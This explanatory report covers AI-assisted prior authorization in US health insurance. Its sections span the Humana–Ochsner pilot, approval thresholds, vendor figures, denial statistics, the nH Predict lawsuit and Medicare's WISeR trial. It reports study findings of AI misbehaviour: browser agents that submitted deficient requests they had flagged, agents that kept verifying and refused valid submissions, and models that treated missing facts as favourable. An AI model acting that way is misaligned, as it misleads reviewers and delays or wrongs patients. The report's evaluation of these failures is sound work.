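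> Did PT, didn't help.

She had the physiotherapy at a clinic outside Ochsner, so her record contains no visits or dates for it. The fourth criterion requires 12 weeks, and the note establishes that she had physiotherapy but not for how long. The model should therefore return "no evidence either way". Returning "met" would be a guess, and "not met" would make it look as if she had skipped treatment. If the form accepts only yes or no, the software has to record the missing fact as one or the other.

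The software cannot complete the form, so it marks the gap and passes the case to a person at Ochsner. That person phones the physiotherapy clinic, learns that the neighbour attended for 14 weeks, adds the record and sends the request. The insurer's software then approves it. The phone call might take a day or two, but the software has already searched the rest of the file.

If Ochsner had sent the request without the physiotherapy record, the insurer's software would have passed it to a clinical reviewer, who would have needed that record too. Managed Healthcare Executive reported that the insurers' 2025 pledge included medical review of requests they do not approve, so a refusal should not come from software alone. But the neighbour would have waited longer, and Humana's one-business-day promise would not have covered her incomplete request.

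The physiotherapy clinic might instead have replied that she went for six weeks and stopped because the exercises hurt. No information would then be missing, but she would not meet the criterion as written, so the case should go to a clinical reviewer.

There may be a quicker way to get the neighbour's missing information. Her insurer probably paid for the physiotherapy, and if so, it already has the date of every visit. HL7 encourages insurers to fill in answers on the form from data they hold, including earlier claims. If her insurer did this, the clinic wouldn't have to make the phone call, and no language model would be needed.

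### Where the AI runs and who approves

Parduhn reported that the AI works inside Ochsner's record system and workflow, which is the only public detail about the pilot's design. No public account covers Humana's own use of AI, the approval step, the threshold for human review or the audit records, so the evidence on those choices comes from other systems and from the standards.

The hospital's AI can search the whole record, including notes that nobody would think to send. But the hospital wants the approval, so its AI's errors may lean towards finding evidence that isn't there, especially if the hospital judges the software by how many requests are approved. The insurer's AI works from past claims and what the hospital submits, and the insurer saves money when it denies a request. Using AI on both sides gives each some check on the other, provided that the insurer's AI examines the notes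 and not just the hospital's summary of them.

A third company can also serve both the insurer and the hospital. *Blue Cross MA and Tufts Medicine Partner with Humata Health and NEHEN* (Pennic, 2026) describes an insurer and a hospital group in Massachusetts that are automating authorizations through Humata Health. Sharing a supplier should reduce arguments about what a criterion means, since both sides can work from one digital version of it, but an error in that version would look correct to both sides.

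Whoever runs the AI, the insurer must decide whether to let it approve requests or only prepare the file. Most insurers using Optum's tool have started with preparation. This is more cautious and lets the insurer compare the software's findings with its reviewers' decisions before trusting it further, but the patient still has to wait for a reviewer.

An insurer that does allow automatic approval needs a threshold for sending a case to a person. One way to think about it is to compare costs. Let *q* be the chance that a request does not really meet the criteria, *L* the insurer's loss if it approves the request anyway, and *c* the cost of a human review. Automatic approval is cheaper for the insurer when

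*q* × *L* < *c*, or equivalently *q* < *c* / *L*.

Suppose a review costs $40. Software could then approve a $400 scan without review if the chance of being wrong was below 10%. For a $20,000 operation, the limit would be 0.2%. That may be why simple, cheap services are the natural place to start. But this calculation includes only the insurer's money and assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. Including the harm to patients from delays would justify more automatic approvals, while including the harm from unnecessary operations would justify fewer.

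A 0.2% limit is hard to meet because errors accumulate over the criteria, so software that is very accurate on each criterion can be much less accurate on whole requests. If it is right about each criterion 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all four right in about 89% of requests (0.97 to the fourth power). With ten criteria, that falls to about 74%. Some of those errors would make a good request look incomplete rather than lead to a wrong approval.

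Estimating *q* for a particular patient is also difficult. A language model can give a confidence score, but the score may not match how often the model is right, so an insurer would have to test it on past cases decided by reviewers. The software could instead use simpler rules that are easier to defend, such as sending a case to a person whenever a criterion has no supporting quotation, two notes disagree, or the evidence is about the other knee.

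The remaining choice is what to record so that someone can later work out why a request succeeded or failed. HL7's guides cover some of these records. The coverage check produces a reference number that the clinic must attach to its bill, linking the bill to the insurer's original answer. There is also an optional trace number for audits, and HL7 advises clinics to keep copies of completed forms.

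HL7's *Documentation Templates and Rules* (2026) defines a label that shows how each answer on the form was produced: software at the clinic filled it in, software at the insurer filled it in, a person changed an automatic answer, or a person entered it by hand. The label must identify any person who changed or entered the answer, but HL7 prohibits naming anyone when the answer came from software alone.

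The label has no value that marks an answer as AI-generated. A diagnosis code that a query copied from the record and a judgement that a language model drew from "good for ten days then back to where it was" would presumably both count as automatic answers from the clinic. The label also doesn't distinguish an answer that a staff member checked and left unchanged from one that nobody checked.

A hospital can fix this by keeping its own log. For each answer, the log would need to record the versions of the model and the criteria, the passages the model received, the sentence it cited, and the name of the person who confirmed the answer. The passages matter as much as the citation. If the insurer refuses the neighbour's operation even though her physiotherapy record was in the file, the passages show whether the search failed to find the record or the model received it and missed it.

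## How fast and how accurate is AI at this work?

The pilot has no published results yet, but Humana and Ochsner both have figures, mostly on speed, from similar work with other companies. Most evidence on accuracy comes from hospitals and universities that have tested language models on coverage criteria and authorization forms, usually with invented patients.

### Humana's figures with athenahealth

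In September 2026, more than 6,000 providers sent Humana nearly 35,000 electronic prior authorization transactions through athenahealth's records software, Pennic reported. Over 70% were touch-free, meaning clinic staff did not have to supply more documents or step in. This is the operating evidence closest to the pilot because it involves the same insurer and kind of request.

A "transaction" may not be a request for approval, though. The athenahealth connection starts with the coverage check from HL7's guides. If the check finds that the plan requires no approval, the staff are done, and the companies could reasonably count that as a touch-free transaction. Pennic stresses that the system does more than check whether approval is required, so the total presumably includes real requests, but no published figures separate them from the checks.

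The touch-free rate for real requests could be well below 70%, depending on how many of the 35,000 transactions only established that the plan required no approval. Seventy per cent of 35,000 is 24,500. If 15,000 of those were such checks, then 9,500 of the other 20,000 transactions went through touch-free, which is 48%. If there were no such checks, the rate for real requests is 70%.

There is no public count of approvals either. The summary of Pennic's article describes the system as "resolving" over 70% of transactions touch-free, but a heading calls the same figure a "submission rate". A submitted request may still be waiting for Humana's decision.

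The touch-free rate also excludes non-electronic requests, which were still the majority at Ochsner in mid-2026. AI may account for little of the rate, since Pennic describes forms filled in automatically from chart data, which fixed rules can do. If fixed rules already get most electronic transactions through, the benefit of the pilot's AI will have to be shown on the rest.

### Ochsner's four-to-five-minute drug reviews

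Ochsner's best-documented AI for prior authorization is a tool for drug requests that it developed with Latent Health. According to MedCity News' *Ochsner Health Scales AI Tool After Its Cuts Prior Authorization Time*, the software learns from past requests which documents a new one will need, then gathers the relevant parts of the patient's record for the pharmacist. Ochsner Health said in its announcement that reviews take four to five minutes, "75% faster than industry benchmarks".

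The benchmark comes from the 2024 CAQH Index, not from Ochsner's own earlier times, according to a footnote in Latent Health's *Ochsner Health pharmacy 96% more efficient with Latent*. Latent Health's *Pharmacy's Moment* (2026) gives the norm as 15 to 25 minutes. CAQH gets such times by surveying organisations. On the dental version of its survey form (CAQH, 2024), organisations report the average minutes each type of transaction took in 2023, and those without records can give a "best estimate". The medical version probably works similarly.

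The 75% figure comes from comparing Ochsner's drug reviews with other organisations' estimates from the year before. The two times may not cover the same work. CAQH asks how long it takes to process a transaction, while Latent's "review" might stop before anyone sends the form or follows up on it. Some of the gap might not come from AI, since CAQH (2026) estimates that the standard electronic format saves 15 minutes per authorization compared with fax, email or mail.

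Times from one workplace before and after it adopted the tool are better evidence, and Latent has published several:

| Health system | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ochsner | Reviewing an infusion drug request | 26.5 minutes | 9.3 minutes |
| Ochsner | Drafting an appeal letter (91 appeals) | 30.6 minutes | 7.2 minutes |
| St. Luke's | Clinical review of a request | 18 minutes | 5 minutes |
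| MetroHealth | Reviewing a request | 25 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Yale New Haven | Reviewing a request | 18 minutes | 3.5 minutes |

These are a vendor's figures for its own customers, with no comparison group. Still, the earlier review times of 18 to 26.5 minutes suggest that the industry norm of 15 to 25 minutes is about right, and times fell by 65% to 81% in every row. The tool probably removes most of the time staff spend searching a chart.

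It is less clear how much more work Ochsner gets done as a result. Latent's 2025 case study reports a 96% rise in monthly output per full-time worker, while its 2026 white paper reports a 39% rise per pharmacist. Latent Health's sales page, *Enterprise Pharmacy Intelligence*, reports that the time per case at Ochsner fell from 31 minutes to 3. These figures may cover different staff, drugs or periods, but they differ too much to base a budget on any one of them.

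The infusion results give a better idea of what to expect. Latent Health reports that each review took 65% less time, but each team member's daily submissions rose only 35%, from 17 to 23. At 26.5 minutes each, 17 reviews take seven and a half hours, a full working day. At 9.3 minutes each, 23 reviews take just over three and a half hours, and someone who only did reviews could finish 48 in a day. Either other tasks, such as sending requests and phoning insurers, now fill the rest of the day, or there were not enough requests to fill it. These results don't suggest that a clinic could cut its staff by 65%.

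A patient can wait days for a decision even when the review takes minutes. MedCity News called the four to five minutes Ochsner's "approval time", which would include the insurer's decision, but Ochsner's announcement refers only to review. At St. Luke's, reviews became 13 minutes shorter, and the average turnaround fell from seven days to three. Saving 13 minutes per review cannot directly account for a four-day drop. More likely, faster reviews let the staff work through a backlog, since the department's queue of referrals shrank from 2,300 to under 800 over a year.

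None of these figures measures how often the tool overlooks something. Latent reports that denials fell by more than 30% across its customers. More complete requests could explain the drop, but so could insurers relaxing their criteria or clinics no longer sending weak requests.

### Speed, touch-free rate, approval rate and correctness

Software that approved every request on arrival would take less than a second, need no work from the clinic, and have an approval rate of 100%. If 90% of requests met the criteria, 90% of its decisions would be correct, even though it had checked nothing.

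Humana's one-business-day promise is about speed, so a quick denial counts towards it as much as a quick approval. The touch-free rate measures how much work the clinic's staff avoid. The approval rate is the share of requests that the insurer, or its software, approves.

Correctness is how often the decision matches the one a careful reviewer would reach using the whole record and the written criteria. Of these measures, only correctness requires someone to judge the cases again, which is probably why companies rarely publish it.

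Humana's supplier Cohere Health states in a company profile on its website, beneath an article by Beerman (2022), that its AI "auto-approves up to 90% of requests". That would save reviewers a lot of time, but the figure doesn't measure accuracy, because it includes any requests that were wrongly approved. "Up to" also suggests that the rate is much lower for some insurers or services.

### Can a language model tell whether a patient qualifies?

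A tool at Duke Health in North Carolina has some of the best published results on real patients. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation and its collaborators built it for four expensive drug treatments, including Ocrevus for multiple sclerosis and Botox for migraine. The tool retrieves notes, laboratory results, orders and diagnosis codes from the patient's record, and a language model compares them with the insurer's criteria. If the patient meets them all, the tool drafts a cover letter and lists the records to attach. If not, it displays an instruction for staff to stop and lists the unmet criteria.

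The team tested the model on past cases, both approved and denied, for which they had written out the correct answers. Across three of the drugs, it got the overall authorization status right in all 83 cases. The 7 errors it made on 970 individual criteria (0.7%) concerned supporting documentation.

These scores are very good, but the test was lenient. When the model got a criterion wrong, the team reviewed the case, refined the instructions or added source data, and tested again until the answer matched. This is a sensible way to build a tool, but the scores describe cases the team had already used to correct it. Even without that problem, a system with a true error rate of 3.6% would have about a one in twenty chance of getting all 83 cases right. Duke began using the tool for Ocrevus in January 2026 and planned to track denials and staff time, which should be more informative.

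Seo, Kim and Kim (2026) set a harder test in *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*. They took South Korea's national coverage rules for 74 drug treatments for cervical, uterine and ovarian cancer and wrote three patient cases for each: one that met every condition, one that clearly failed at least one, and one that lacked a necessary fact. Three cancer specialists and an insurance review nurse checked the 222 cases. The nurse and the specialists initially agreed on 95% of the answers and settled the rest by discussion.

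Six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then read the official rules and classified each patient as eligible, ineligible or impossible to determine. Overall accuracy ranged from 77.9% to 88.7%. The results differed sharply by type of case:

| Correct answer | Share the models got right |
|---|---|
| Eligible | 93.2% to 98.6% |
| Ineligible | 86.5% to 97.3% |
| Impossible to determine | 44.6% to 70.3% |

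When a fact was missing, the models usually treated it as favourable. Each model classified 28% to 50% of the incomplete cases as eligible, and at most 5% as ineligible. Seo and colleagues attributed 196 of the 235 errors to filling in missing information. In the knee replacement example, the equivalent error would be to read "Did PT, didn't help" and conclude that the neighbour had done the full 12 weeks.

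The models did worse when the rules were more complicated. For uterine cancer, where one treatment had 11 conditions, they recognised only 17% of the incomplete cases. They often missed conditions that appeared in a footnote or depended on the heading above a table. Telling the models to check each condition step by step did not significantly help, and converting the rules from a PDF to structured text lowered accuracy.

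Some of these errors are more defensible than they look. A doctor who sees no record of earlier treatment may reasonably infer that the patient has had none, but the study counted any missing fact as a reason to withhold judgement. Insurance reviewers often have to be that strict. The study probably made the task easier in one respect, by giving the models tidy lists of facts instead of a real record to search.

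The models date from early 2026 or before, and their makers have since released stronger ones, so the exact scores are out of date. It is still worth testing whether models fill gaps, because the more capable ones did not always do so less often. GPT-5 Mini, a small model, recognised more of the incomplete cases (55.4%) than the larger GPT-5.4 (44.6%).

Much of the difference between Duke's near-perfect scores and the 78% to 89% in the Korean study probably comes from preparation. Duke's team worked on one drug at a time and corrected errors. Seo and colleagues gave every model one standard prompt for all 74 treatments and deliberately made a third of their cases incomplete. Humana and Ochsner could plausibly match Duke's results on a few common services. Keeping that accuracy across hundreds of services would take similar work for each one, and more whenever the criteria change.

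### Preparing and sending the request

The clinic does more than judge the criteria, and language models have been able to do some of that other work for a while. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (Awan and Raza, 2026) tested three models that are now old, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by having each write letters for 45 invented patients in five specialties. The models' average scores ran from 11.69 to 11.98 on a 12-point scale for clinical content and presentation, and Awan and Raza detected no invented clinical facts in the 135 letters.

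The models wrote persuasive letters but often left out routine items that insurers need, such as billing codes and the period for which the doctor wanted approval. A program that only writes persuasive letters would not address these omissions. They should be easy to fix in a system like Ochsner's, because a structured form can require a billing code and the record can often supply it.

Sending the request adds another risk. *Hard to Halt* (Nie, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested browser agents, which are language models that operate web pages by themselves, using a mock insurer website and 836 synthetic patient records for genetic sequencing requests. Some records supported the request, while others had deficiencies that should have led the AI to hold it back.

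Gemini 3 Pro completed 95% of its tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94%, but both also submitted almost all of the deficient requests. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model, completed only 56% and held back 17% of the deficient requests. Yet Gemini 3 Pro identified 91% of the issues when Nie and colleagues had it assess the records without operating the website.

At least in models of that generation, the ability to detect an incomplete request is evidently separate from the ability to stop it. The obvious remedy is to have one step check the criteria and an ordinary program block any request with an unresolved gap, so that the agent doesn't decide whether to submit. Nie and colleagues similarly recommend splitting the work among several agents under human supervision.

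The hardest test covers whole cases, from the first look at the record to the final decision. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 pieces of health care software and gave AI agents a handbook of 1,290 documents. Of the 75 tasks, 25 involved preparing and pursuing prior authorization requests for a clinic, and 25 involved reviewing them for an insurer. A practising health worker and five of the researchers reviewed each task's reference solution. An agent passed a task only if it satisfied every check on its actions and written work.

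The best agent on the clinic's tasks used GPT-5.5 and passed 29.3% of them, while the best on the insurer's tasks used Claude Opus 4.6 and passed 41.3%. The Opus 4.6 agent was also more consistent. It passed 40% of the insurer's tasks on all three attempts, almost the same as its average, while the GPT-5.5 agent passed only 16% of the clinic's tasks on all three.

Chen and colleagues then connected a clinic's agent to an insurer's agent and ran 23 of the cases from end to end. The clinic's agent had passed about 30% of these cases when working alone, but the two agents together passed none. In most runs, the insurer's side never finished the medical director's decision. The result matters for any plan to use AI on both sides, although Humana and Ochsner have not announced one.

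One missed step in a long task counts as a failure, so these scores do not mean that 70% of patients would get the wrong answer. Without a full human baseline, nobody knows how many of the tasks an experienced nurse would pass under the same rules. The agents also worked across a whole simulated office, while a hospital would normally give software a narrower job and fixed steps.

Of 5,886 failed attempts, about 35% involved errors of clinical judgement, such as drawing the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. In another 23%, the AI never took a required final action, and in 13% it misread the policy. Invented facts accounted for less than 1%, so checking quotations against the record would catch few of these errors.

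Too much caution was also a problem in this simulation. When the agent preparing requests had only part of the handbook, it sometimes kept verifying details and then refused to submit. It did slightly better with no handbook. For insurer reviews, removing the handbook's operating guidance cut the pass rate from 32% to 17%. Nie and colleagues, by contrast, had found agents that would not stop. Whether software sends too much or too little seems to depend heavily on how its designers set it up, so results from one product are a poor guide to another.

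Both sets of agents used models from spring 2026 or earlier, and current models would probably score higher. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) offers another way to check this. It has 135 tasks in a mock health record, two insurers' portals and a fax system, with a public leaderboard for new models.

### What happens to the human reviewers

Even accurate software changes the job of the people who review the requests it doesn't approve. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests, of which 9,000 meet its criteria. Its software approves 80% of those and mistakenly approves 5% of the other 1,000. It never denies a request, so the rest go to clinical reviewers.

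| | Meet the criteria | Fail the criteria | Total | Share that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
| Approved by software | 7,200 | 50 | 7,250 | 0.7% |
| Sent to reviewers | 1,800 | 950 | 2,750 | 35% |

The insurer could truthfully say that software approves 72.5% of requests at once and that more than 99% of those approvals are correct, even though 1,800 patients who qualified still had to wait for a reviewer. The 50 wrong approvals amount to an error rate of 0.7%. By the earlier cost rule, if a review costs $40, that rate is worth accepting for services that cost less than about $5,800, which includes most scans but not a knee replacement.

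The 5% is also an assumption, and it may be too low. If many of the 1,000 requests fail because a fact is missing, the Korean results suggest that a model could wrongly approve far more of them. At 28%, the lowest rate in that study, the software would wrongly approve 280 requests.

Reviewers now receive 72.5% fewer requests, but their workload falls by less. Suppose a request that meets the criteria takes 10 minutes to review and one that fails takes 30, because a doctor has to confirm the denial and someone has to explain it. Before automation, the 10,000 requests took 2,000 hours. The remaining 2,750 take 775 hours, a fall of 61%. But the software has probably removed the easiest of the requests that meet the criteria. If the rest of those take 20 minutes each, the total is 1,075 hours, a fall of 46%. The average review would then take more than 23 minutes, up from 12, so keeping the old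 daily quota would mean rushing the hardest cases.

The denial rate of a reviewer who judged every case perfectly would also rise, from 10% to 35%. The insurer as a whole now denies 9.5% of requests, slightly fewer than before, but someone who saw only the reviewers' figures might think the reviewers had become much stricter.

Better software makes the shift larger. If it approved 95% of the requests that qualify and still only 5% of the others, reviewers would get 1,400 cases, and 68% of them would fail. A nurse who reviews these cases all day may start to expect a reason for denial in every file, even though 450 of the files belong to patients who qualify. The insurer could counter this by mixing in some requests the software has already approved, without telling reviewers which they are. That would take extra hours but would also help the insurer find out how many of the software's approvals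 are wrong.

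## Could automation lead to wrongful denials?

Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024. Some of those patients presumably met the coverage criteria, so wrongful denials can happen without new software. Automation could cause more of them or prevent some. Parduhn described the Humana and Ochsner pilot as automating the request, and it is not publicly known whether a person or software at Humana would deny one.

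### How often insurers refuse a request

Federal rules required many insurers to post their 2025 denial rates by the end of March 2026. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) compiles figures from the largest insurers in three markets. Axios summarised them as at least one denial in every eight requests. Humana posts its figures by contract. Its *Prior Authorization Metrics* covers one Medicare Advantage contract with 1.3 million standard requests, and its *Louisiana Prior Authorization Metrics* covers its plan in Ochsner's home state for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes.

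| Plans, 2025 | Standard requests denied | Urgent requests denied | Appealed standard denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, largest insurers | 12% | 10% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, largest insurers | 14% | 12% | 47% |
| Affordable Care Act marketplace, largest insurers | 18% | 16% | 43% |
| Humana, one Medicare Advantage contract | 7.0% | 17.4% | 56% |
| Humana, Louisiana Medicaid | 4.9% | 30.5% | 31% |

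Humana denies a smaller share of standard requests than its main rival, UnitedHealth Group, but it requires approval more often. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), Humana handled 2.2 requests per member that year and denied 5.8% of them, while UnitedHealth Group handled 1.0 and denied 12.8%. Both work out to about 13 denials for every 100 members. If Humana drops requirements for services it nearly always approves, its denial rate will rise even if it denies no additional requests.

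Humana denies urgent requests more often than standard ones, whereas four of the six large Medicare Advantage insurers that KFF examined deny urgent requests less often. The reason is unclear because the published figures don't break requests down by service. Urgent requests may include more requests for expensive care after a hospital stay, which insurers deny unusually often.

The 12% for Medicare Advantage is also well above the 7.7% that KFF found for 2024, but the two rates are calculated differently, so the gap doesn't show that denials rose. The 2024 rate counts every request equally. The 2025 rate covers only the largest insurers and weights them by membership. UnitedHealth has many members but few requests, so its 17% denial rate raises the 2025 average more than it would if every request counted equally.

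### What a reversed denial proves

Few patients appeal. Across Medicare Advantage in 2024, patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of denials, and insurers reversed 80.7% of those at least in part. In the contract above, Humana received 1,561 appeals for 91,491 standard denials, a rate of under 2%, and reversed 870.

The 56% reversal rate covers only the denials that people appealed, and they probably appealed the ones they expected to win. Applying it to every standard denial in the contract would mean that Humana wrongly refused about 51,000 requests, which seems unlikely. Counting only the 870 successful appeals gives an error rate of about 1%, which seems just as unlikely because it assumes that everyone who gave up had no case. Appeals take time, and some patients are too ill to pursue one.

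Humana notes on every page of its figures that a reversal "does not necessarily indicate an inappropriate initial prior authorization decision", because the insurer may have received more information or the patient's condition may have changed. That is fair. Suppose Humana refused a patient's knee replacement because her file didn't show how long she had physiotherapy, then approved it on appeal once the clinic sent the record. The reviewer would have judged the original file correctly, but the patient would still have waited weeks for an operation she already qualified for.

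An insurer may also reverse a denial it still considers correct. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. If the reviewer overturns the denial, that hurts the plan's star rating, the quality score that Medicare publishes, so reversing early can be safer for the plan.

The pilot's effect on denials depends largely on how many come from missing documents. Ochsner's Oravetz said in 2024 that missing documents are often the cause. If so, software that finds a missing physiotherapy record before anyone sends the request should prevent some wrongful denials. This is the best reason to expect the pilot to help patients.

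### Care after a hospital stay

Overall denial rates don't show which services are refused most often. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarises two reports in which the Office of Inspector General, the watchdog for the US health department, examined requests for care after a hospital stay. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

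| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

These patients are often recovering from strokes, brain injuries or several serious illnesses at once, and an initial denial delayed their care by five to six days on average. The average stay in a long-term care hospital cost traditional Medicare $43,000 in 2023, and the average stay in inpatient rehabilitation cost $24,000. Insurers therefore have the most to gain from reviewing this kind of care, and some patients could probably manage with cheaper care.

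The skilled nursing figures look the worst for insurers. Insurers refuse these stays least often, but they reverse 95% of the denials that patients contest. Although late paperwork might explain some of the reversals, insurers are probably refusing many stays that they would struggle to defend.

A Senate subcommittee had similarly found in 2024 that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied post-hospital care at much higher rates than other services between 2019 and 2022. Neither investigation's denial rates can show whether software was responsible, because an insurer with strict criteria and no AI could have the same rates.

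### The nH Predict lawsuit

In December 2023, members of Humana's Medicare Advantage plans sued the company in Kentucky over its use of a prediction tool, nH Predict, for these patients. The tool compares a patient's diagnoses, age, living situation and physical function with those of earlier patients to estimate how long the patient should need care. Humana hired a contractor, naviHealth, to review such care.

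The members allege in *Plaintiffs' First Amended Class Action Complaint* that Humana used the tool "in place of real doctors". According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025), they also allege that staff were not allowed to depart from the tool's result and faced discipline or dismissal if they did. One member, Sharon Merkley, alleges that Humana denied the same care seven times within 30 days, each time after a successful appeal.

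Humana calls the allegations "categorically false". Its lawyers wrote in the *Rule 26(f) Joint Status Report and Proposed Discovery Plan* (2025) that physicians make every decision to deny such care, considering each patient individually and applying only Medicare's criteria. But Humana does not deny that it has used nH Predict. Its lawyers argue in the same document that the proposed group of plaintiffs includes millions of members for whom Humana never used the tool, which implies that it used the tool for others. The dispute is mostly about how much the physicians relied on the tool's estimate.

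In August 2025 the judge let four claims go ahead: breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, unjust enrichment and fraud. The judge dismissed four other claims under state insurance and competition laws, and the plaintiffs had already conceded three of those claims. At that stage a judge has to assume the allegations are true, so the ruling was not a finding that Humana did anything wrong.

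The surviving claims are also narrower than the publicity about the case suggests. They depend on whether Humana promised its members an individual assessment by medical professionals and gave them something else. The plaintiffs could win back part of their premiums without proving that any particular denial was wrong, so a ruling for either side would provide little evidence about the tool's accuracy.

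The best-known number in the case is the plaintiffs' allegation that patients won over 90% of their appeals. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that posts spreading in September 2026 gave the tool a "90% error rate" when describing a parallel case against UnitedHealth. That number seems to be the reversal rate among the few people who appealed, rather than an error rate for all denials. The inspector general's 95% for skilled nursing makes the plaintiffs' figure believable for that kind of care, but the 43% for inpatient rehabilitation doesn't support it.

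JD Supra's *AI Litigation Insights* also reports their claim that Humana knew only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal. That may be right as a share of all policyholders, most of whom never receive a denial, but it would be far too low as a share of denied patients. In the federal data, patients contested 18% to 36% of denials for care after a hospital stay.

The two sides are still gathering evidence. By July 2026, Humana had handed over fourteen batches of documents and three former naviHealth employees had handed over some, according to the *Joint Status Report* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until October 15, 2026 to ask for class-action status and Humana until January 13, 2027 to respond. The plaintiffs' final reply is due that April, so a decision is unlikely before then.

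The pilot appears to use a different kind of software, one that quotes the medical record. A reviewer can check a quotation about a failed injection against the record in seconds. Reviewers have no comparable way to check an estimate, based on how other patients did, that a patient will need 17 days of nursing care, and they may be tempted to treat that average as a limit.

### WISeR, the public test

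WISeR, the six-state trial in traditional Medicare, is the largest public test of AI-assisted review. Tahir reported that it covers 13 services the administration considers prone to fraud or misuse, including steroid injections in the spine, skin substitutes for wounds, nerve stimulator implants and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. CMS plans to run the trial until the end of 2031.

CMS pays WISeR's contractors a share of the spending their reviews avert, so they can earn money by refusing a request. Think Global Health's *AI Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* quotes Kevin Mehta, a consultant, who called WISeR "a procedurally weak experiment with a structurally biased compensation design". Humana also saves money when it refuses care, but unlike a WISeR contractor, it has to pay for the hospital stay if the patient gets worse. This makes the contractor's incentive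 to refuse cruder than Humana's.

BBC Science Focus' *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* reports that, as a safeguard in the trial, a clinician at the contractor must review any refusal by the AI. It also reports that CMS expects answers within 72 hours.

Sen. Cantwell's office published April 2026 figures from the University of Washington's hospitals, where responses to prior authorization requests took 15 to 20 days on average and almost 100 patients were waiting for spinal injections. The office says responses took one to three days before WISeR. Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorization before 2026, so it is unclear what those earlier times measured, but 15 days far exceeds CMS's own standard.

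Tahir's June 2026 article describes how the change affected Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who drives two and a half hours each way for injections to treat back pain. In February, he learned on arrival that he now needed approval. He drove back a month or so later for the injection. His clinic then wanted another visit, which Curry described as "just to fill out a piece of paper", and he didn't go. Other patients and health workers told Tahir about errors, confusion and long waits.

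AI software can read a file in under a minute, so it probably does not account for most of a 15-day wait. The delay more likely comes from too few reviewers, missing documents, or slow handling after the decision. In a June letter to CMS, 31 House Democrats asked separately for the time a contractor takes to decide and the time that then passes before it issues the tracking number (Rep. DelBene's office, 2026). This suggests that they suspected slow handling after the decision. They wanted an answer by July 15, according to Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*.

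There is less evidence of wrongful denials than of delays. EFF, a digital rights group, sued for CMS's records and obtained contracts, internal status reports and complaints from clinics. EFF says the records show widespread delays and denials and include reports of harm to patients. Complaints help identify problems but are a poor measure of how common they are, because satisfied clinics don't file them.

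Any denial rate for WISeR would also need a baseline. KFF found that traditional Medicare refused 22.9% of the requests it reviewed in fiscal year 2024, before WISeR began and for a short list of other services. If WISeR's contractors refuse a quarter of requests, that alone would not show that AI made reviews harsher.

CMS argues that the WISeR trial will save money and protect patients from unsafe or unnecessary care. An earlier programme of prior authorization for routine ambulance trips saved Medicare about $650 million over four years. WISeR's savings will be harder to measure because, on the day it started, CMS also imposed a flat price for skin substitutes that should cut spending on them by about 90%.

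Some of the opposition is to prior authorization itself. Senator Patty Murray told OPB in *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026) that it causes burdens and delays, "especially when dictated by AI". The House Appropriations Committee has voted twice to bar spending on WISeR. Congress left the first ban, from September 2025, out of the final law, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*. The newsletter article *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* reported the second vote and said that ban was also unlikely to survive.

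WISeR is a poor guide to how fast the Humana pilot will be. It required clinics to get approvals they had not needed before and used contractors new to the job, while Humana and Ochsner are automating a process they have shared for years. WISeR is more informative about human review as a safeguard, because patients faced long waits even though clinicians had to review refusals.

### If people make every denial

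Insurers mainly respond to worries about AI by saying that their software only approves requests. "We do not and will not automate denials," John Kontor of Optum told Becker's Payer Issues, and Humana makes a similar argument in court about its physicians. This limit prevents a software bug from denying care to thousands of patients overnight, but automation can still cause harm in several ways.

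People who work with a reliable computer tend to stop questioning it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. A reviewer who has found the software's summaries correct 50 times will probably not search the full record on the 51st. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, the software passed 1,800 requests that met the criteria to human reviewers. If it had overlooked a decisive note in a third of those, and the reviewers caught half of the omissions, they would refuse 300 patients who qualified. The insurer could still truthfully say that a person made each decision.

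The most direct evidence of deference at Humana is the allegation that managers forced staff to follow nH Predict, which goes beyond deference. Humana disputes this, and no court has ruled on it. The plan for gathering evidence covers the number of denials in cases where reviewers used nH Predict and the roles of physicians and support staff. Those records could show how often physicians departed from the tool's estimate, which would be better evidence than either side's account. A low rate would not prove deference by itself, because physicians would also rarely depart from estimates that were usually right.

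The American Medical Association wants insurers to give detailed clinical reasons for each denial and to disclose more about their algorithms, Undark reported. Detailed reasons would make it easier to spot when a reviewer has deferred to the algorithm. If the reviewer has to write "no record of 12 weeks of physiotherapy" instead of "criteria not met", a clinic that has the record can see at once that the reviewer did not have it.

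The models in the Korean study of cancer drugs erred mostly towards approval, but they did not have to search a long record. When software misses evidence in a real record with hundreds of notes, the omission usually counts against the patient.

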